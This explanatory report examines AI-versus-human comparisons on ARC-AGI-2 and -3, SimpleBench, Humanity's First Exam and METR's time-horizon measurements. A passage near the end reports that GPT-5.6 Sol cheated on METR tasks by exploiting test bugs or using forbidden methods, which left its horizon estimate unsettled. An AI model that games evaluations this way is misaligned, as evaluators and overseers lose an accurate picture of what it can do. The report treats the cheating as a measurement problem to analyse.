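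### ARC-AGI-2: two human scores for one test

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but combined several rules in each puzzle. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area with holes, resize the colored objects and fit each into the hole with the same shape. In others, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went. People took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a puzzle, but could solve many of the first version's puzzles almost instantly.

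In May 2025, o3 scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to be meaningful. By the end of the year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at a cost of $0.81 per task. Software from the startup Poetiq had the model check and revise its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per task. By spring 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Think had reached about 85%.

Whether that beat people depends on which human score we use.

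| Human baseline | Human score | Human lead over Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant | 60% | −25 points |
| Panel, at least two people solve each task | 100% | +15 points |

Both baselines have been used in public comparisons. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, December 2025) called a score of 75% on the public tasks well beyond human level. However, the foundation's leaderboard listed the human panel at 100%, which would have put people 25 points ahead.

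The panel score follows from how the foundation chose the tasks. It paid 407 people to try a large pool of candidate tasks, and an average of nine or ten people attempted each one. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved it, or at least one part of it, within two tries. The panel is therefore guaranteed a score of 100%, even if only two of nine people solve each task.

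Selecting tasks in this way favors people, much as adversarial filtering does. It also lets in some tasks that people solved by luck. Suppose each of nine people has an independent one-in-nine chance of solving a task. At least two of them would solve about 26% of such tasks, and those tasks would pass.

The average score is uncertain too. Chollet and colleagues report success rates from 62% to 75%, depending on how they group the attempts. The forum post estimates about 53% for the tasks used to score AI models, based on an average of 4.8 people solving each one. According to the post, participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each solved task, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. People with more time or a different incentive might have scored higher.

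All these averages are below 85%, so Gemini Deep Think did better than the typical participant. It is much less clear how it compared with the best participants, because each person tried only about 33 of the 1,848 test grids. A strong solver might well beat 85% on the full benchmark.

Entrants in the foundation's contest for open-source systems caught up later. The winning score on the private tasks was 24% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the results released on December 4, 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Entrants had to run their systems offline, so they could not use the most powerful commercial models. ARC-AGI-2 is now close to saturation.

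### ARC-AGI-3: finding out how a game works

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No one explains what the moves do or how to win. The instructions to AI models say only that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win.

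The player therefore has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games is less useful.

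In a preview contest in 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which moves were likely to change the screen and explored widely, relying on chance to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers of the full version tested levels with up to a million random moves to make sure luck would rarely get a player past the tutorial.

The foundation tested more than 450 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no training. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished.

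### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions, meaning moves that a player makes in the game. Thinking, taking notes and running code don't count. The score for a level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the middle one. A system that needs twice as many actions as this person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. A system that uses fewer actions can score up to 115%, which lets a very efficient level make up for a slightly inefficient one.

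Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 5. The following example is hypothetical.

| Level | Human baseline (actions) | AI system (actions) | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

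The score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 64% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 9% + 5 × 0%) / 15, or 22.6%, even though the system completed four of the five levels. A cap also stops efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. Without finishing the fifth level, the system could not have scored above 10/15, or 66.7%, however few actions it used. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

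To save money, the foundation stops a model when it reaches five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished the first level of every five-level game just before this limit, and no other levels, would score about 0.3% (4% divided by 15). The best models at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they may have done little more than slowly complete some of the tutorial levels.

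The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is another panel score: it means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. One game was finished by all ten people who tried it, another by only two of 14. The human baseline leaves out anyone who failed to complete a level, so a system that scores 100% has matched the typical successful player, which is harder than matching the typical participant.

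In April 2026, the foundation also changed the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player. One lucky choice could make the second-best player's result almost impossible to match, so the change made a score of 100% easier to reach. The foundation said the effect was about half a percentage point, but AI scores were near zero at the time, and the effect on a strong system could be larger. If the second-best player needed 16 actions and the median player needed 20, a system that took 20 would go from 64% to 100% on that level.

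### Who leads now

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what information the model keeps. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using the adapter raised the model's score by 37 points. The adapter gives the model no information about the games.

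The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, because people remember what they were thinking a few moves ago. With it, GPT-6 Astra had already passed the human baseline by September 2026. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the highest possible score.

The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies because every model works under the same rules. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in that setup, 81.2%, which is still below the human baseline. But that baseline comes from people who completed the levels, and many testers did not. The average person would also score below 100%, so this result doesn't show that typical people do better than the model.

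### Memory, tools and harnesses

The software that connects a model to a task is often called a *harness*. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The foundation originally reported official scores without a special harness, reasoning that a truly general system would not need outside help with each new task.

OpenAI objected that this setup threw away useful reasoning. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of one public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. By September, the foundation was publishing results both with and without such settings. OpenAI's objection was reasonable, since the settings are useful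 for many long tasks and give the model no hints about ARC-AGI.

Researchers at Duke University designed a harness for particular games after studying three public ones. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another public game, but in a different case the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who build them, and that the benefits may not carry over to new games.

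The foundation also doesn't count results on the public games. To show how little these results mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games, so this result isn't comparable with the scores in the table. The foundation lists most results of this kind on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores.

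### Numbers instead of pictures

People see the games as pictures, while a model may have to read each frame as a list of 4,096 numbers, in which a moving shape is hard to spot. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the early human lead came at least partly from the input format.

The foundation's reply relies on the Duke result. Claude Opus 4.6 received the game through the same interface in both tests, so the format could not have made the game unsolvable. But the Duke harness let the model write code to search and transform its record of earlier frames. That code may have done some of what people do by sight, so the result doesn't rule out a perception problem in models without the harness.

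The latest scores make the objection matter less for current models. GPT-6 Astra turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. A model that can do this depends less on seeing the game as a person does.

### Cost

People are still much cheaper than AI. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. Human testers got through about nine games per session and were paid less than $20 per game, including the bonus. The foundation also had to pay for staff and a testing center, but these costs are unlikely to close the gap.

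More reasoning didn't always make GPT-6 Astra more expensive to run. In the standard setup, it cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer moves at the higher setting. Costs on the grid puzzles had already fallen by a lot. According to the forum post, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.90 per task, less than the $5 bonus people earned for solving one.

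### Training on similar puzzles

Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but not from being trained on similar tasks. A developer can use a model to generate thousands of grid puzzles and then train it on them, as with mathematics problems that have checkable answers. After enough of this training, the test puzzles may no longer be meaningfully new to the model.

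The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. ARC-AGI uses that color code, but the instructions had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material, but this doesn't show how much its score depended on that material.

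For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation responded by making the hidden games unlike the public ones and leaving specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. The second rule is hard to enforce because companies don't have to disclose what they trained on. Scores in the standard setup rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months, and general progress and practice on similar games could both have contributed. Testing the systems on new games from designers unconnected with the benchmark would help show how much each contributed. If the systems scored much lower on these games while people did as well as before, practice would be the likely explanation for the earlier rise.

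### Does using fewer moves mean learning faster?

Counting actions also favors AI systems in some ways. A model can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score, while a person with 20 minutes per game will often learn faster by trying something. The testers' bonus depended on finishing games, with nothing extra for using fewer actions. They might have used fewer if they had known that performance would be measured by the number of actions.

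*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that action counts reveal differences that pass-or-fail scoring hides, but warns against defining good reasoning as humanlike efficiency. A system can use the same number of moves as a person and still reach the solution in a very different way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader concern that a benchmark built around one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

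Chollet's own definition also takes into account everything a system knew before the test, but the action count covers only what happens during a game. A model that needs 15 moves after training on enormous amounts of text and code has used far more experience than a person who needs 20. The results show that AI systems now adapt to these games in fewer moves than people, but not that they need less experience overall.

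Commercial video games could provide another test, because their makers don't design them around AI's weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, but that game came out in 2004 and fans have published detailed guides to it. A better comparison would use a newly released game that both people and models are playing for the first time.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. It may be harder to find such tasks that most people can do.

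## Simple questions that AI answers correctly most of the time

The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to be unfamiliar. Other tests use ordinary questions, about everyday situations or the contents of a photograph, to check whether humans still do better than AI. They include SimpleBench, from 2024, and Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The best models now score above the human baseline on both when they answer each question once. But they still get some simple questions wrong on some tries, and Humanity's First Exam measures how often.

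### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. In a made-up example of a trick question, Ana lights six candles on a cake, then two more, and carries the uncovered cake through heavy rain for ten minutes. How many candles are burning when she arrives? The answer is zero, not eight, because the rain will have put them all out.

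In *Simple Bench*, an early page about the test he created, Philip put English speakers' scores above 90% and the leading models' scores below 50%. Nine people who took the test averaged 83.7%. The first models scored far lower, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, reached 76.4%, according to an older copy of SimpleBench.

At the end of June 2026, SimpleBench's makers still described it as a test on which everyday human reasoning surpassed frontier models. The top model, Claude Fable, had scored 81.9%. The makers have since crossed out "Still Surpasses" in the test's heading, along with the claim that people outperformed every model.

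Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overtook people with a score of 86.6%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, reports this score from a copy of the ranking dated September 8, 2026. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%, 0.1 points below the human score. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck these figures later, but the crossed-out words also suggest that the human lead had ended.

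### How little nine people settle

The nine participants were native English speakers with at least high school mathematics. Each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers, or about one per question. That is too few to show which questions people find hard.

Nine people are also too few to estimate the average precisely. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points in their scores is a reasonable assumption, because luck alone would produce about 7 points on a 25-question test even if all nine people were equally good. The standard error of the average would then be 10/√9, or 3.3 points. For a sample of nine, a 95% interval extends 2.3 standard errors in each direction, so it would run from about 76% to 91%.

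That interval contains the 81.9% score that the makers reported as below human level, the 86.6% score that surpassed it, and the 90% that Philip originally expected. The human lead may have ended well before September 2026, or typical people may still be slightly ahead. With the same spread of scores, narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take about 100 people.

The choice of questions also favored people. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the benchmark's makers wanted questions easy for people but challenging for the models of the time.

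### Repeats and rewordings

SimpleBench reports each model's average score over five runs. A model that averages 80% might answer the same 80% of questions correctly every time, in which case users could learn which questions to avoid. It might instead answer each question correctly in four runs out of five, and users could then ask several times and take the most common answer.

Asking each question five times can distinguish these models. The first answers 80% of the questions correctly at least once (pass@5) and the same 80% correctly every time (pass^5). The second answers every question correctly at least once, but none correctly all five times.

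A model can also reliably answer one wording of a question correctly but fail on another. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from the older test MMLU lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper treats the drop as evidence that models had partly learned the familiar wording, though rewording can also make a question harder for anyone.

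An earlier test, ReliabilityBench, gave models 27 versions of each of 401 questions. Its human sample of 189 people aged 19 to 78 was much larger than SimpleBench's, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026). Humanity's First Exam combines repeated tries with variations on each question and includes images.

### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about basic mistakes by leading models. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, grouped them under 23 skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

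Each new question, called a *seed*, had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail it.

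This is a mild form of adversarial filtering, because one wrong answer in 20 was enough for a question to be included. If every model had an independent 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, the question would still have a 46% chance of passing the filter. GPT-6.2 Astra, which now leads the ranking, was not one of the five models used for filtering. Still, the filter probably makes the exam overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general.

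The filtering and review left 321 seeds, and the final exam has 136 families covering 20 skills. Each family has a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. That makes 544 prompts, of which DeepMind keeps 432 private to limit contamination.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The main score is *family pass^4*. A model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

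The published scores fit this definition better than a looser one that requires only one right answer to each of the four prompts. The top five models each got about 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. At 96%, a model with independent errors would get all four prompts right about 85% of the time (0.96 to the fourth power), and it would normally do better if its errors came in clusters. The lowest family pass^4 among the five was 80.5%, so the standard is evidently stricter than four right answers.

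DeepMind collected six answers to each prompt. The usual way to estimate the chance of getting four tries all right is to take every set of four answers from the six and find the share that are all correct. If five of the six answers are right, that share is only a third. One wrong answer among the 24 for a family can therefore lower its estimated score from 100% to 33%.

| Model | Prompts right on a single try | Family pass^4 |
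|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Average of the top five models | About 97% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | – | 18.6% |

These scores date from November 24, 2026. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra still led on December 4 and that the order can change with how much reasoning each model does. Because the test has only 136 families, GPT-6.2 Astra's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

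The exam is close to saturation when models need to succeed only once in four tries. On that measure, called family pass@4, the twelve models that Kelly and colleagues chose to represent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100%. The same models scored between 18.6% and 92.4% on family pass^4, which requires success on all four tries. Even the weak models can usually find the right answer, so the models differ mostly in how consistently they find it.

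### What the pattern of errors implies

The drop from 97% to 85.8% is much smaller than it would have been if the errors were independent. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same calculation gives 70%, but it scored 92.4%.

Many of the models' errors must therefore fall in the same few families. The table compares three distributions of errors, each of which gives 97% accuracy on a single try.

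| Where the errors fall | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly and independently | 97% | 61% |
| In 14% of families, where about one answer in five is wrong | 97% | 86% |
| In 3% of families, where every answer is wrong | 97% | 97% |

The middle row matches the top five models' average. The last row doesn't fit because those models all scored 100% on family pass@4, so none of them failed every attempt at any family. The real distribution is surely less tidy than the middle row, but that row suggests that a leading model is almost perfectly reliable on most of these simple tasks and noticeably unreliable on perhaps 19 of the 136.

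Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks as its errors add up. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy on each step would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps. If errors instead cluster in certain kinds of steps, a long task without those steps would nearly always succeed, while a task with ten of them would fail about nine times in ten.

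Clustering also makes the problem easier to manage if users know which kinds of answer are unreliable. They could check only those, or have the model repeat them several times and use the most common answer. Voting this way helps only when the most common answer is right, which a family pass@4 of 100% does not guarantee.

### Why most of the errors are visual

Kelly and colleagues classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or path in an image made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounts of objects made up another 23%.

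Part of this is due to the mix of questions. Because 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image, about 58% of the errors would come from those prompts even if models were equally likely to fail on every prompt. The 73% figure implies that models failed about twice as often on prompts with images as on text-only ones, or slightly more often if some of the errors on image prompts weren't visual.

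Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text and symbols. One likely reason is that a model that misreads an image then reasons from wrong information. If it counts three mugs when there are four, more reasoning won't correct the count. Models may struggle with the analog clocks in Stanford HAI's report for a similar reason, since telling the time is easy once the positions of the hands are known.

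Kelly and colleagues tested the models without tools such as web search and code execution so that the scores would reflect the models themselves. Some products let a model crop and enlarge an image before answering, and the exam doesn't measure how many of the visual errors would remain with that help.

### How people did on the same questions

People also took part in the exam's development, but under an easier standard than the 16-answer one applied to models. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

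Four raters answered 136 seeds each, for a total of 544 answers. At 90.8% accuracy, 494 of these matched the official answers and 50 did not. Since no seed had more than one wrong answer, one of the four raters was wrong on each of 50 seeds, or 37% of them. These errors may have been careless slips, but the questions were not so easy that everyone always got them right.

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try, seven points above the raters' average of 90.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the model was scored on all four prompts in each family and the raters only on the seeds. But the question selection favored people in two ways, by keeping questions that models had missed and dropping those that two or more raters had missed. If every rater had the same chance of answering each question correctly, an average of 90.8% after this selection would correspond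 to a true accuracy of about 87%.

The raters' score of 90.8% and the top models' 85.8% are not directly comparable, because the first requires one right answer and the second requires 16. The five-point difference can therefore give the misleading impression that people are ahead.

If people are as accurate on the variations as on the seeds, they would meet the stricter standard, getting all 16 answers right, between 21% and 90.8% of the time. The lower figure assumes that their errors are independent, and the higher one that each rater always passes some families and always fails the others. The rate could not exceed 90.8%, because nobody can get all 16 answers right more often than they get one of them right.

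Under that assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is higher than the average rater could have scored, though by less than its standard error. Claude Fable 5.2's 73.7% could be above or below the average rater's score. The exam therefore shows that AI models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than people.

Testing people properly would take some care, because a person who sees the same question four times in a row will remember the first answer, while a model starts afresh each time. Researchers could mix the questions and spread them over several days, but tired or bored participants might then make mistakes they would avoid in ordinary life. Paying raters for accuracy would help show whether their 50 errors came from haste or difficulty.

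Google is also asking the public for new everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a contest that runs until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes. If it adds the winning questions to the exam, the models' scores could fall even though the models haven't changed. The new questions would need their own human baseline, since many people may also get them wrong.

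## Long software tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks that take people longer than everyday questions like those in SimpleBench, and it reports the results in human working time. In March 2025, a leading model had about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 50 minutes. By November 2026, the best models had the same chance on tasks that take about a work week. But when OpenAI employees delegated tasks of two to four hours to the company's models, the models succeeded without help only 46% of the time.

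### How the time horizon works

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a set success rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure it. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

METR first hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in 4 hours and another in 9, the length is 6 hours, the square root of 4 × 9.

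Each agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope s sets how much success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon h of 120 minutes and a slope s of 0.6. At an 80% success rate, success is four times as likely as failure, so s × log₂(h / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.31 is 4.96. The 80% horizon t is 120 / 4.96, or about 24 minutes.

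| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of the agent |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same agent's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

### What the figure does not mean

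A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because agents can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were clustered, like the leading models' errors on simple questions.

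A developer cannot lengthen a task by adding more of the same work. A thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon is also far from being able to do someone's job for a day. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a new hire, and an experienced employee might finish the same task much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

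### From 50 minutes to a work week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. The longest horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. If the trend continued and held for real software work, AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take humans a month within five years.

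In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, recent progress looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
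|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About the same, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The models hadn't changed, so the difference came mostly from the choice of tasks, along with some chance variation and a change in the testing software. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks are used. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the release, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' computing spending.

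METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026, and no slowdown had appeared by then. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models still did worse than people on some tasks that depend on judgment. On tasks whose results can be checked, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a work week, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits both figures to the news site The Information.

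| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a work week | – |

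The estimates in the table fit the reported pace. The estimated horizon grew from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached between six and seven hours. This is only a rough check, because the last row comes from a different set of tasks.

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes could therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five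 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet less impressive than it looks. The later growth isn't affected in the same way, because difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. But the data contained few tasks longer than eight hours, so they provide little evidence on whether the relationship holds for week-long tasks.

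### How long tasks get their lengths

METR timed people on most of its tasks, but on few of the long ones. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates. The work-week figure therefore depends largely on judgments about how long people would take.

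Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. If METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours, it would have to pay for 240 hours of skilled work. Fifty of these tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

Even measured times can understate a task's length, because the geometric mean leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two more give up. The recorded length is 2.9 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed 12 hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be 5.1 hours, and a model that solved the task would deserve credit for a much longer task than the one recorded.

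ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR itself suspects that its horizon estimates are too high, because its testers lacked the background knowledge that professionals have in their usual jobs and so probably took longer than an expert normally would.

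The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by half, every horizon is also too short by half, and the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. An error that changes with the length of the task could distort that growth. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models' horizons would be too low compared with older ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the published data and has asked METR for more.

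### Few long tasks, and cheating on some of them

Early estimates depended on very few tasks near the limit of what the models could do. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours when METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved none of them. Most were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other long tasks.

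Time Horizon 1.1 added more long tasks, but models soon solved many of those too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a wide interval. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which it usually fails. Without them, METR has to extrapolate beyond the data, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

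Cheating made the next estimates even less certain. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
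|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts attempts that used an illegitimate shortcut as failures, which is the right choice for measuring how much acceptable work the model produces. This may understate what the model can do, since it might also have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes may overstate it. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

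METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. A longer suite alone won't solve this problem, because models can also cheat on longer tasks.

### A horizon relative to human reliability

A 50% success rate is an arbitrary standard, and people don't meet it on every task either. In METR's tests, people succeeded less often as tasks got longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR tested, which is where the model's success curve crosses the human one. This shows more directly than the usual horizon whether people still have a lead.

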